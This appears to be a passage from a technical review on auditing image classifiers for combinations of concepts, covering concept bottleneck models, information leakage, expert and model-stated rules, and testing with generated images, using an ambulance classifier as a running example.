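A contrastive set doesn't show what the classifier will do when the set's concepts are missing from the scene. Even if erasing "blue sky" from the embedding changes the label from "ambulance" to "van", the classifier might still recognise an ambulance photographed at night. An ambulance service cares how the classifier handles photographs, so it would have to test it on those as well.

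### Guarantees for neurons without names

Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026), in *OPTIMUS-Prime*, avoid the monotonicity assumption by working out the worst case exactly. They look at the neurons that feed into the last layer, and require each neuron's output to lie between 0 and 1. For each rival class, the worst possible lead of the predicted class is

worst lead = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ (kept neurons) + Σ min(0, wᵢ) (all other neurons)

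where *xᵢ* is a neuron's output, *wᵢ* is the number of points it gives the predicted class relative to the rival, and *b* is the starting difference. A free neuron does the most damage at 0 if its weight is positive and at 1 if its weight is negative. If the worst lead is above zero for every rival, the kept neurons are sufficient whatever the others do. The method starts with all the neurons and discards them one at a time until it can't spare any more.

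In the earlier example with points, let each concept be a neuron with an output of 1. Keeping only the light gives a worst lead of −1 + 3 − 3 = −1, so this method rejects {light}, which the faster check accepted. Keeping the light and the cross gives −1 + 3 + 2 − 3 = 1, so it correctly accepts that pair.

The guarantee requires large sets. On a small network trained to recognise cats, dogs and birds, the sets contained an average of 354 to 434 of the 512 neurons, depending on the order in which the method discarded neurons. They are this large partly because the guarantee covers every combination of outputs between 0 and 1, including many that no photograph would produce. Most networks don't limit their outputs to this range, so Hoarau and colleagues trained one that does.

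The neurons have no names either. Hoarau and colleagues count each neuron as a concept, whatever it responds to, and show the selected neurons together as a heatmap over the picture. The guarantee applies to the neurons, not the highlighted pixels, so it can't show that the light and the sky are enough.

### A few features per picture

*VISIONLOGIC* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) sets a much weaker requirement and gets much smaller sets. It ranks the neurons before the last layer, which it calls features, by how much each adds to the predicted class. It then adds the features one at a time, with all the others set to zero, until the network's original label scores highest. This is close to the check that takes little compute, and in the example with points it would stop once it had added the light.

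The median number of selected features per ImageNet picture was one for ResNet-50, three for the vision transformer ViT, four for ConvNeXt and seven for Swin. The networks differ from the one in *OPTIMUS-Prime*, but most of the gap between seven features and 354 probably comes from the definition, because Geng and colleagues only require the features to be enough when the rest are zero. They also found that many features are active far more often than they are selected. In one ViT class, a feature was active in 78% of the pictures but selected in only 10%, so how often a feature is active is a poor measure of how much the label depends on it.

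To find out what a feature responds to, Geng and colleagues use a saliency map to choose a region, blur it, and check whether the feature's output falls below a threshold. If it doesn't, they try a larger region. This worked in 274 of 276 tests on ViT, with regions that typically covered 24% of the picture. It worked in 116 of 129 tests on ResNet-50, but the regions typically covered 46%. Blurring randomly placed boxes of about the same size worked in 105 of those 129 tests, so the ResNet-50 result is only weak evidence that the feature depends on the chosen region.

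A person then has to look at the regions and name them. One ResNet-50 feature responded to both fox ears and church tops, perhaps because both are triangular. If a feature can represent either of two things, a list of selected features doesn't translate directly into a conjunction of concepts.

Geng and colleagues also tested whether the explanations help people. Across three tasks, 465 participants studied pictures with the classifier's answers and then predicted its answers for new pictures. Each participant saw one kind of explanation or none. The scores below are relative to participants who saw no explanation. CRAFT, like ACE, discovers concepts automatically.

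| Task | VisionLogic | ACE | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 1.25 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Otter or beaver | 1.10 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

In the husky task, VisionLogic was significantly better than every alternative. In the otter task, it was significantly better than ACE and CRAFT, but not significantly better than no explanation. The differences in the fox task were not significant. The husky result is encouraging for finding a biased classifier, but participants only had to predict labels, not say whether the classifier needed two concepts together.

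### Four versions of one embedding

An auditor who already suspects that the classifier combines the light and the sky can test this with two concept vectors, from captions for "flashing light" and "blue sky", without searching for sets or assuming monotonicity. The auditor classifies four versions of each picture's embedding: the original, one without the light, one without the sky and one without either. The four labels show whether the classifier follows an AND or an OR in that picture, as far as the erasure can be trusted.

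Bhalla and colleagues give some reason to treat the two concepts as separate directions. They placed two pictures in opposite corners of a blank image and found that CLIP's embedding of the result was roughly the average of the two pictures' embeddings. The match was far from perfect, with a cosine of about 0.76, so CLIP may also represent something about the combination that neither embedding captures. Erasing the directions for light and sky would not necessarily remove it.

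To find an interaction in the class scores, the auditor would have to erase the concepts earlier in the network, so that later layers can still combine what is left. *LEACE* includes a procedure for this, concept scrubbing, which erases a concept from every layer in turn. It was designed for language models and needs examples labelled for each concept. For the ambulance classifier, the auditor would also have to check that erasing the sky at each layer does not also erase the light. Otherwise, the auditor could again mistake one concept for two.

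## Rules built into the classifier, written by experts or stated by the model

Every method so far starts with a finished classifier and works back to the concepts behind its answers. An auditor could skip that work if the rule were already available because designers built it into the classifier, experts wrote it down, or the model can produce it on request. Such a rule may match a decision without being the reason for it.

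### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model classifies a picture in two steps. A concept encoder gives each named concept a score between 0 and 1, and a label predictor computes the class from those scores alone. Training the model requires pictures labelled with both concepts and classes.

This makes the ambulance query easy to run without new photographs. The auditor sets the scores for "flashing light" and "blue sky" to each of the four combinations of 0 and 1, leaves the other scores unchanged, and reads the four resulting labels.

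The label predictor is usually a linear layer, which adds up points for each concept, so the class scores have no interactions between concepts. A linear layer can't do some tasks. In *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024) trained bottlenecks to add two handwritten digits. A sum of 8 can come from "3 AND 5", "4 AND 4" and several other pairs, and the bottleneck with a linear layer scored 0%.

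### Choosing a rule from memory

Their own model, Concept-based Memory Reasoning (CMR), learns a list of rules during training. Each rule gives every concept one of three roles: it must be present, it must be absent, or it is irrelevant. For each picture, a neural network called the selector picks one rule, and the model checks that rule against the predicted concepts. With two rules, the whole decision is

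ambulance = (rule 1 selected AND rule 1 holds) OR (rule 2 selected AND rule 2 holds)

A computer can test this formula for every combination of concepts and every choice of rule before anyone uses the classifier. For example, if every rule for "apple" requires "blue" to be absent, the model can never predict "apple" when "blue" is active. On photographs of celebrities, Debot and colleagues verified that their model never predicts "wavy hair" when it has predicted "bald". *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025) extends such checks to constraints between concepts, such as "black wings" ruling out "white wings". The guarantees apply to the predicted concepts, so if the encoder fails to detect blue, the model can still classify a blue object as an apple.

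In two tasks with known rules, CMR found all the rules in every run. The first task was the digit sum. The second task was to tell whether a coloured digit was odd or even, and CMR also learned that the colour was irrelevant. The next table compares CMR's accuracy, in per cent, with that of other models. The bird figures use a different measure, on which guessing scores 50.

| Task | Bottleneck, linear layer | Bottleneck, small network | CMR | Network without concepts |
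|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 0.0 | 97.4 | 97.3 | 83.3 |
| Same, without concepts for 0 and 1 | 0.0 | 72.5 | 94.7 | 83.3 |
| Celebrity faces | 49.0 | 50.3 | 63.2 | 65.3 |
| Bird species | 50.6 | 55.8 | 60.1 | 64.1 |
| Written reviews | 45.2 | 83.7 | 85.1 | 88.7 |

CMR loses little accuracy, but the second row suggests a problem. When the concepts for 0 and 1 were removed, the small-network bottleneck lost 25 points and CMR lost less than 3. The missing information must have reached CMR's answer some other way, most likely through the selector, which sees the whole image. Debot and colleagues prove that the selector can produce any answer, whatever the concepts are, if it can choose among three suitable rules (one that always holds, one that requires every concept to be present and one that requires every concept to be absent). They acknowledge that the selector then simply stands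 in for the label.

A less extreme case would also mislead an auditor. Suppose the rules for "ambulance" are "light" and "light AND cross", and the selector picks "light" under a blue sky and "light AND cross" under a grey one. An ambulance with a light but no cross then gets the right label only under a blue sky, although neither rule mentions the sky. Debot and colleagues add a training term that pulls each rule towards the concepts in the pictures it is used on, which should make this less likely. But the term applies only to pictures where the right answer is "yes", and the selector could still let the sky affect the label by choosing a rule that the picture doesn't satisfy.

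An auditor can trust a proof that the model never outputs "ambulance" unless it also predicts the concept "light". But the sky may still affect the model's decisions even if "sky" doesn't appear in the rules.

### Logic gates over pairs of concepts

Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues (2025), in *LogicCBMs*, put a layer of logic gates between the concept scores and the classes. Each gate takes two concepts and can become any of the 16 two-input operations, including AND, OR and XOR. Ordinary logic has no gradients for training, so they replace it with formulas like those in the earlier XOR example, such as ab for AND and a + b − 2ab for XOR. The network learns a weight for each operation, and the gate outputs the largest weighted result. A linear layer then adds up the gates' outputs to score the classes.

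The gates raised accuracy from 75.2% to 81.1% on the CUB bird photographs and from 55.4% to 68.5% on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. On a scene dataset with more than 500 classes, accuracy stayed at about 85%.

Vemuri and colleagues tested whether the gates learn the right logic by generating scenes of spheres, cones, cubes and cylinders whose classes followed known rules. The network recovered every rule they report, including "NOT (c1 XOR c2) AND c3", and made no errors. It also learned two- and three-way XOR, but for those it trained directly on the truth tables.

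In the shape test, however, the gates' outputs were the class labels. For photographs, the linear layer adds up many gates, and a single gate is then no longer a rule. For example, take an AND gate and an XOR gate for the light and the sky, and give the XOR gate half the weight:

ab + ½(a + b − 2ab) = ½a + ½b

Together they are equivalent to the adding classifier, which has no interaction, so an auditor who found only the AND gate would wrongly infer one. Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*, found a similar problem in tabular data. Their network, built only from AND and OR nodes with optional NOTs, recovered the rules of tic-tac-toe exactly, while a competing model with a final linear layer spread them over many nodes.

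Vemuri and colleagues also chose the pairs at random, because random pairs worked as well as learned ones. Their bird model had 250 gates for 312 concepts, which form 48,516 pairs, so any given pair had about a 0.5% chance of getting a gate. An ambulance classifier built this way would probably have no gate for the light and the sky, whether or not the pair mattered. The auditor would do better to set the two scores to each of their four combinations and read the labels, as with any bottleneck.

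### Hidden information in a concept score

That test assumes that the score for "light" reflects only the light. Suppose the encoder gives lights a score of 0.95 under a blue sky and 0.75 under a grey one, and the label predictor outputs "ambulance" when the score is above 0.85. The classifier then outputs "ambulance" only when the sky is blue. But an auditor who sets the light's score to 1 will get "ambulance" whatever the score for the sky, and would wrongly conclude that the sky is irrelevant.

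Researchers call this leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines two kinds using mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A tells you about B:

- Task leakage: I(predicted light; label) > I(true light; label)
- Inter-concept leakage: I(predicted light; true sky) > I(true light; true sky)

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would fix the example above, and Debot and colleagues round theirs for this reason. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) shows that rounding is not always enough. Studies of bottlenecks usually give every picture of a bird species the same concept labels, decided by majority vote, so a bird is labelled with a leg colour even if its legs are out of view. These labels match what annotators recorded for the individual picture only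 about 82% of the time. A network can get them all right by recognising the species and then, in effect, looking up its concepts. With such labels, a linear classifier could identify the species from a bottleneck's scores with 69% accuracy, and rounding the scores lowered this only to 68%.

Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the true concept labels of individual pictures, and the best reached 37.5% accuracy, compared with the more than 70% reported for widely used bottlenecks. To find the source of the difference, they restricted the encoder to patches of 33 by 33 pixels. The accuracy achievable using the scores then fell from 72% to 43%, so most of the extra information came from outside the patch that showed the concept.

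Even with small patches, the encoder could rely on the wrong one. With species-wide labels, the strongest patch was near the correct part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts, because the network often used the head to predict features of the body. With labels for individual pictures, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts. Similarly, if every ambulance photograph is labelled "flashing light", an ambulance encoder's score for the light may depend on the stripe.

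Saralajew and colleagues point out that the 37.5% is not a strict ceiling, since the labels are noisy and leave out shades that a network can detect. Vemuri and colleagues reached 64% from true concept labels, probably because they used 312 concepts rather than the usual reduced list of 112. That is still 17 points below their full model. When they gave concept accuracy 100 times more weight in training, the full model's accuracy on birds fell from 81.6% to 41.9%. Harder training may explain some of the fall, but the result suggests that the model's concept scores had been carrying other information.

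Espinosa Zarlenga replies that some leakage is necessary because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. In a bird task with only 22 concepts, a bottleneck without leakage reached 47.6% accuracy. A model with 500 extra unnamed numbers beside the concepts reached 73.3% and predicted the concepts about as well. It also responded properly to corrected concepts if training had included cases where the true concepts replaced the predicted ones. For each species, an average of 4.3 of its five most heavily weighted inputs were also in the top five of the model without leakage, compared with 4.45 between two models without leakage trained from different random starts.

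This is a good defence of such models for people who want accurate answers and the ability to correct them, but it helps an auditor less. The model evidently uses the named concepts, but if "blue sky" isn't among them, the sky could still affect the label through any of the 500 unnamed numbers. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanation is then only partial.

A low leakage score doesn't show that a classifier uses its concepts. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) turns the two definitions of leakage into scores, and *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports them for four designs. One design scored almost zero because it predicts the label from the picture and not from its concepts. A more direct check is to change the sky in a photograph and see whether the concept score for the light changes.

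### Rules that experts write

FLUENT leaves the classifier's answer alone and looks for an expert's rule that fits the picture. Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, start with rules such as "a bumble bee has a fuzzy body AND NOT dense hair on its hind legs". They take a network already trained on other images and train a label predictor and a separate predictor for each concept on its features. They also measure how often each predictor is wrong. The score of a rule is then

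P(predicted label | rule's class) × Π P(predicted concept | true concept) × P(true concept)

where the product covers the concepts in the rule, in the states that the rule requires. If a rule contains an OR, FLUENT adds up the products for all the ways of satisfying it. It chooses the rule with the highest score and reports that rule's share of the total as its confidence.

For example, suppose the experts' rules are "light AND stripe → ambulance" and "NOT light AND NOT stripe → van". The concept predictors are right 90% of the time, each concept appears in half the pictures, and the label predictor is right 60% of the time. The label predictor labels a picture "van", but the concept predictors find a light and a stripe. The ambulance rule scores 0.4 × 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.081, and the van rule scores 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0015. FLUENT would choose the ambulance rule with 98% confidence. That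 rule is probably true of the picture, but it can't be the reason the classifier labeled it "van".

To evaluate FLUENT, Mirhaji and colleagues generated pictures with 16 invented concepts, three classes and two rules per class, and tested 12 pretrained networks on 300 of the pictures. With one ResNet-50, the label predictor was right for 39.0% of the pictures, while the class implied by FLUENT's rule was right for 85.3%. The class implied by the rule differed from the classifier's answer in 66.7% of cases.

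Even when the two agree on the class, the rule may be unrelated to how the classifier reached its decision. If the auditor adds "light AND blue sky → ambulance" and "light AND NOT blue sky → ambulance" to the list, the first factor in the formula is the same for both rules because they belong to the same class. The choice between them then depends entirely on the separate concept predictors, so on a sunny day FLUENT will choose the rule with the blue sky, whether or not the classifier uses the sky.

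Two versions of ConvNeXt V2 illustrate this. Both predicted the label correctly in more than 94% of the generated pictures. FLUENT found the right rule 93.7% of the time with the version whose concept predictors were 93.3% accurate, but 54.0% of the time with the version whose concept predictors were 56.9% accurate. Since each class has two rules, 54.0% is close to chance.

On 600 photographs of three groups of bees, FLUENT chose the expected rule in 43.8% to 98.2% of cases, depending on the network. The rule's class was less accurate than the classifier's own answer for all 12 networks, by 1.5 to 21.8 points. These figures are less reliable than those for the generated pictures because all 600 photographs were also used to measure the label predictor's errors, and nobody had checked which concepts were visible in each one.

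Mirhaji and colleagues state that the rule does not reconstruct the classifier's decision process. FLUENT is meant to teach people how an expert would justify a label, and it includes pictures of what each concept looks like. An expert would be unlikely to include the weather in a rule about ambulances.

### Rules that a model states

Multimodal (vision-language) models can classify an image and state a rule in the same reply. Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, tested four of them on pictures of flowers, pets, textures and everyday objects. In each trial, the model saw one or five labelled examples of each of two to four classes, and then classified a new picture. In one condition it gave only the label. In the others it also had to give one of these:

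- a short explanation in ordinary language
- the smallest list of visible features that supports the label
- a list of features, if-then rules based on the examples, and the rule that the new picture best satisfies
- statements in description logic, a formal language for ontologies

Over 2,080 runs, the models' accuracy in per cent was as follows.

| Required output | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3 VL 8B | Llama 4 Scout |
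|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 96.9 | 94.4 | 95.1 | 88.5 |
| Ordinary language | 97.2 | 94.1 | 92.7 | 90.3 |
| Features | 96.9 | 93.1 | 93.8 | 88.5 |
| If-then rules | 95.8 | 94.4 | 92.4 | 86.5 |
| Description logic | 96.2 | 92.4 | 83.0 | 88.9 |

Average accuracy fell from 93.8% with the label alone to 90.1% with description logic. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues conclude that explaining is harder than predicting, but most of the fall comes from Qwen3 VL 8B, the smallest of the four models. Without it, the average would fall by less than one percentage point. The best models of late 2026 are much stronger than these four, so stating a rule may now reduce accuracy even less.

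Another language model scored the explanations from 1 to 5 on nine qualities. If-then rules got the highest marks for being specific (4.1) and for naming features that separate the classes (3.9), while description logic got 2.9 and 3.1. Explanations that named such features tended to accompany correct answers. The correlation was 0.30 to 0.35 in every format except description logic, where it was 0.21.

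None of these scores shows that the stated rule caused the answer. The judging model was given the new picture, the possible labels and the reply, so it could check whether a rule fitted the picture but not whether the classifying model had used it. A model that recognises a petal pattern and then makes up a suitable rule would score well. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues also saw a model name the right flower but give the wrong number of petals.

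If an auditor asked such a model why it labelled a picture "ambulance", it would probably mention the flashing light and the red cross, because people usually describe ambulances that way. It could give the same answer if the label had depended on the blue sky. To test the stated rule, the auditor would have to remove the light or the sky from the picture and see whether the label changes.

### An ambulance classifier already in use

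If a classifier that an ambulance service already uses is a concept bottleneck, an auditor can read and test its rules, as long as the concept scores are checked for hidden information. Most classifiers are not built this way, and replacing one with a concept bottleneck would only let the auditor answer questions about the replacement.

The auditor could also train a bottleneck to copy the existing classifier's answers. The bottleneck would use its rules to make decisions, but those rules would show only an association with the original classifier's answers, as rules mined from that classifier's outputs do.

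FLUENT can use the existing classifier's labels, but the rules it selects describe the photographs. A multimodal model can be asked about its own answers, but it can only guess at the reasons for another classifier's answers, as a person would.

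## Minivans taken for snowplows: generating images of each combination

To test how a classifier handles a flashing light under a grey sky, an auditor can generate a few hundred such pictures, run the classifier on them and count the mistakes, then do the same with a blue sky and compare. This requires no rule or explanation, works with any classifier, and supplies combinations that are too rare to find in photographs.

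Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues built an early version of this approach at Bosch, called PromptAttack, and described it in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023). It uses a text-to-image model, which generates pictures from captions, to search for combinations of attributes on which a classifier does badly.

### From a grid to a ranking

PromptAttack starts with a grid of attributes, which for minivans had 4 viewpoints, 4 sizes, 13 colours, 6 kinds of weather and 15 backgrounds, or 18,720 combinations in all. A template turns each combination into a caption, such as "rear view of small orange minivan in front of snowy forest". The word "minivan" gets extra weight so that the generator is less likely to leave the vehicle out. Stable Diffusion v1.5 generates 16 images per caption, and PromptAttack ranks the combinations by the median probability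 that the classifier assigns to a wrong class.

The detailed captions matter because a generator given a plain caption rarely produces unusual combinations. Metzen and colleagues compared 40,000 images generated from the caption "An image of a car" with 40,000 generated from captions covering 100 combinations of colour, background and type. With the plain caption, at least one combination appeared in fewer than one image in 10,000. With the detailed captions, every combination appeared in at least one in 200. CLIP classified about 89% of the images from detailed captions as showing the combination in their caption.

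Using the median keeps the other 11% from distorting the ranking. Suppose 3 of 16 pictures show real snowplows, which the classifier rightly gives a snowplow probability of 1, and the other 13 show minivans and score 0.02. The mean is 0.20, which looks like a serious error, but the median is 0.02. But the median can hide a real error. If the classifier gives 5 of 16 genuine minivans a snowplow probability of 1 and gets the rest right, the median is still close to zero, although the error rate is 31%. An auditor who can remove stray pictures should count errors instead of taking the median.

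### Which minivans failed

Metzen and colleagues tested five networks trained on ImageNet, using 1,230 of the combinations. These are some of the strongest confusions they found:

| Network | Mistaken for | Minivan in the caption | Median probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Snowplow | Small, orange, from the rear, snowy forest | 0.317 |
| ViT-L/32 | Snowplow | Small, orange, from the rear, snowy forest | 0.285 |
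| ViT-B/16 | Snowplow | Small, orange, from the rear, snowy forest | 0.275 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Snowplow | Huge, purple, from the front, snowy field | 0.129 |
| VGG16 | Pickup | From the front, sunny, people | 0.344 |
| ViT-L/32 | Pickup | From the front, sunny, people | 0.328 |
| ResNet50 | Police van | Large, green, from the front, lightning, house | 0.323 |
| VGG16 | Police van | Small, yellow, from the rear, rainy, city | 0.293 |

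The captions describe the pictures only loosely. Metzen and colleagues note that "lightning" usually produced a brightly lit scene without lightning, the people were often missing, and many "rear" views were side views.

Each probability in the table is the largest of 1,230 medians, each based on only 16 pictures, so it is probably a little too high, and it is not an error rate. Larger samples give better figures. In one, VGG16 labelled 25% of the pictures of small orange minivans in snowy forests as snowplows, while ConvNeXt-B mislabelled 1% of the same pictures this way. Metzen and colleagues take this as indirect evidence that the pictures do show minivans.

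The most useful result for multi-concept queries is from ViT-B/16. When Metzen and colleagues changed only the size, colour, weather or background in a plain rear view of a minivan, the network still consistently labelled the pictures as minivans. When they changed all four together, it labelled 300 of 1,000 pictures as snowplows. The network's labels therefore depend on a combination of attributes. The experiment doesn't show which two or three of the four are essential, and the effects of the changes on the network's underlying scores may simply add up until they cross a threshold.

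Metzen and colleagues suggest that snowplows are more often orange than minivans and more often photographed in snowy forests, and that a rear view hides the plow. They also divided the variation in the snowplow probability among groups of attributes and found that at least three attributes were needed to explain most of it. The scores for these groups are cumulative, so they seem to include each attribute's separate effect. If so, they are weaker evidence of a combination than the 300 pictures.

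To test whether the error occurs with real photographs, they picked 16 that matched the snowplow caption from a large web collection. Each network labelled 6 to 8 of them as snowplows. ConvNeXt-B mislabelled 6, although it had mislabelled only 1% of the generated pictures. Six out of 16 is compatible with a true rate of about 15% to 65%, but not with 1%. The search may have favoured photographs that look unusually like snowplow scenes, and there was no comparison group of ordinary minivan photographs. Still, it would be unwise to treat an error rate from generated pictures as the rate on real ones.

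### An AND planted in CLIP

Metzen and colleagues also planted errors in a classifier to check whether PromptAttack would rank the right combination first. They built the classifier from CLIP and the captions "an image of a car" and "an image of a truck". The classifier multiplies each caption's similarity to the picture by 100 and converts the results to probabilities.

To plant an error for red vans in forests, they added three captions, one each for a red car, a car with a forest background and a van. Only the lowest of the three similarities counts, and its share of the probability goes to "truck". This acts as a soft AND, because one missing attribute is enough to prevent the error.

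For example, suppose a picture of a red van in a forest has a similarity of 0.27 to "car", 0.24 to "truck" and at least 0.275 to each added caption. The scores are 27, 24 and 27.5, where 27.5 is the lowest score among the added captions. "Car" gets only 37% of the probability, so the classifier answers "truck". If the van is in a desert instead and the picture's similarity to the forest caption is 0.23, that lowest score drops to 23 and "car" gets 94%.

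They planted 20 such combinations, one at a time, and PromptAttack ranked all 100 combinations of colour, background and type. With 16 or more pictures per combination, the ranking was nearly perfect. It depended heavily on how well the pictures followed their captions, and surprisingly little on picture quality. Two newer versions of Stable Diffusion did much worse than v1.5 because the vehicle's colour leaked into the background.

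This is stronger evidence than Balayn and colleagues could get from their date stamps, because here the decision rule is known. But PromptAttack tested every combination in this small grid, so the result doesn't show how often it would find an error in a grid too large to test in full.

### Twenty-five combinations instead of 15,625

Six attributes with five values each form 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, so testing them all with 16 pictures each would take 250,000 pictures. Combinatorial testing uses a smaller set, chosen so that every pair of values from two different attributes appears together at least once. Here, 25 combinations are enough, which requires 400 pictures.

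To build the set, number each attribute's values from 0 to 4. Give the first two attributes the values *a* and *b* in all 25 possible ways, and set the six attributes to

a, b, a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b, a + 4b

keeping only the remainder after division by 5. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, for example, the combination is 1, 2, 3, 0, 2, 4. Any two of the six numbers are enough to work out *a* and *b*, so each pair of values appears in exactly one combination. No smaller set can work, because two attributes alone already form 25 pairs.

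Pairwise coverage misses most combinations of three or more values. The set has a one in five chance of including a particular trio of values and a one in 25 chance of including a particular group of four. If a classifier fails only on orange minivans seen from the rear in snow, pairwise testing will probably miss the problem.

Metzen and colleagues therefore covered every trio of attribute values, using 1,230 combinations. That is close to the minimum, since the three largest attributes alone form 13 × 15 × 6 = 1,170 trios, but it is only 7% of the grid. The snowplow caption specifies all five attributes, and the untested 93% may include a worse caption.

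The test is weak even for a pair in the set, because the pair appears with only one choice of the other four attributes. If that combination fails, any of its 15 pairs could be responsible, or a larger group of attributes. If it passes, the pair might still fail with different choices of the other four. Pairwise testing is good for finding suspect combinations, which then need their own experiments.

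Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, measured how much pairwise testing misses in models that answer questions about pictures. They combined five kinds of image damage with five kinds of typing error in the question, each at four strengths, and ran all 400 joint changes for each question. They then took the questions that a model had answered correctly in the original form and after each of the 40 single changes. Qwen2.5-VL failed on 29% of these questions under at least one joint change, and Qwen3-VL failed on 26%.

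This table shows the share of the affected questions that 25 joint tests per question would have found:

| How the 25 tests were chosen | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise coverage | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Changes on which other models had failed | 80% | 80% |

Pairwise coverage was only moderately better than chance, partly because many questions fail under just a few exact combinations of damage and strength. More than a quarter of the questions that passed every single-change test still failed under at least one pair of changes. An average would have hidden this, since fewer than 0.6% of the individual joint tests failed. Blur and typing errors are not concepts in the way a flashing light is, but the result shows that testing changes one at a time can miss failures.

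### The ambulance as a two-by-two experiment

For the ambulance query, the auditor already has a suspect and needs only four groups of pictures: light on or off, under a blue or a grey sky. Every picture should show an ambulance, so that the right answer is always the same, and the streets, vehicles and viewpoints should be equally varied in all four groups. Suppose the classifier answers "ambulance" this often:

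| | Grey sky | Blue sky |
|---|---|---|
| Light off | 36 of 400 (0.09) | 44 of 400 (0.11) |
| Light on | 124 of 400 (0.31) | 356 of 400 (0.89) |

By the formula from the first section, the interaction is 0.89 − 0.31 − 0.11 + 0.09 = 0.56. If the pictures are independent, its standard error is

SE = √( Σ p(1 − p) / 400 ) = √( (0.098 + 0.214 + 0.098 + 0.082) / 400 ) ≈ 0.035

where the sum is over the four groups. The 95% confidence interval is 0.56 ± 1.96 × 0.035, or about 0.49 to 0.63. With 400 pictures per group the standard error can never exceed 0.05, so an interaction of 0.15 would usually be detectable. For the 300 ordinary photographs discussed earlier, it was about 0.16.

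The counts are meaningful only if the auditor samples the pictures without looking at the classifier's answers. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Riccio, 2026) presents a method that steers a generator towards realistic pictures on which a classifier fails. This finds failures efficiently, but the share of failures among such pictures doesn't measure how common failures are in general.

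Making all four versions of the same 400 scenes is better still. The auditor can then compute the interaction for each scene, counting "ambulance" as 1 and any other label as 0, and average the results. The standard error is the standard deviation of the 400 values divided by √400.

For example, the combining classifier from the two-by-two example could treat scenes like this:

| Share of scenes | When the answer is "ambulance" | Interaction in each scene |
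|---|---|---|
| 60% | Only with both light and blue sky | 1 |
| 20% | Whenever the light is on | 0 |
| 10% | Always | 0 |
| 10% | Never | 0 |

These shares reproduce its rates of 0.90, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10. The average interaction is 0.60. Its standard error is 0.024, compared with 0.035 for independent pictures.

Matched scenes can also reveal combinations that don't show up in the four rates. Suppose the classifier follows "light AND sky" in half the scenes and "light OR sky" in the other half. Its rates are 1 with both concepts, 0.5 with only one and 0 with neither, so the interaction is zero and the two effects seem simply to add. But when the interaction is calculated for each scene, it is 1 in half of them and −1 in the rest.

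Sets of pictures made from the same scene aren't independent. Four sets from each of 100 scenes could provide as little information as 100 independent sets, which would double the standard error expected from 400 independent sets. Wan and Wang account for this by resampling whole source images when they compute their intervals.

Keeping everything else fixed also requires a decision about the light. A clear sky comes with hard shadows and bright reflections, which look wrong under a grey sky. If the auditor changes them along with the sky, the experiment tests the effect of the weather, not just the colour of the sky, although an ambulance service probably cares more about the weather.

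### When the generator draws something else

A generator that ignores part of the caption puts pictures in the wrong group. If 30% of the "light off" pictures show a flashing light anyway, the combining classifier's measured rate with only a blue sky rises from 0.10 to 0.34, its rate with neither concept rises from 0.10 to 0.16, and the interaction falls from 0.60 to 0.42.

That example is realistic because generators are bad at leaving things out. In *NegT2IBench*, Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) tested 11 generator set-ups on 4,800 prompts. The pictures were right 85.0% of the time when the prompt asked for a colour, as in "a red cup", but only 31.3% of the time when it excluded one, as in "a non-red cup". In 41.5% of the failures across the benchmark, the picture showed exactly what the prompt had ruled out.

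Commercial models also handle negation poorly. Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, use prompts such as "a desk without a lamp" and score how much the negation changes the result. Open models scored below 0.038, and GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image scored about 0.09. The auditor should therefore ask for "a grey, overcast sky" rather than "a sky that isn't blue". The light is harder to rephrase, since even "unlit" is a negation.

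Generators can also put a colour in the wrong part of the picture. *Imbalance in Balance* (2025) lists this leakage among their common faults, along with missing objects and entangled concepts. If a caption mentions a flashing blue light, the generator may well turn a grey sky blue. If that happened in 20% of the pictures meant to show a light under a grey sky, the combining classifier's rate for that group would rise from 0.30 to 0.42 and the interaction would fall to 0.48.

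Better generators reduce these problems but don't remove them. In *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025), people accepted 96.7% of the pictures that Gemini 2.5 Flash Image generated from simple prompts. On harder prompts with three to ten elements, many of them odd, the best model got everything right only 35.8% of the time.

The auditor therefore has to check the pictures, but can automate most of the work. Elfatairy and colleagues find the objects with a detector and then test each requirement separately. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their checker scored 0.72 against the majority of three people, while individual annotators scored 0.66 against the other two. Vision-language models can also check the pictures, but all eight that Elfatairy and colleagues tried were less accurate when the question contained a negation. To check that a light is not on, it is safer to ask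 "Is the light on?" and expect a no than to include the "not" in the question.

Checkers also go out of date. Kamath and colleagues found that the checker in the original GenEval, a widely used benchmark, accepted 75.4% of Gemini's pictures, while people accepted 93.1%. Its detector was trained on an older set of photographs and can miss a dining table drawn from an unusual angle. If a checker like this wrongly rejected more pictures under one sky than under the other, the groups would no longer be comparable, so a person should look at a sample from each group.

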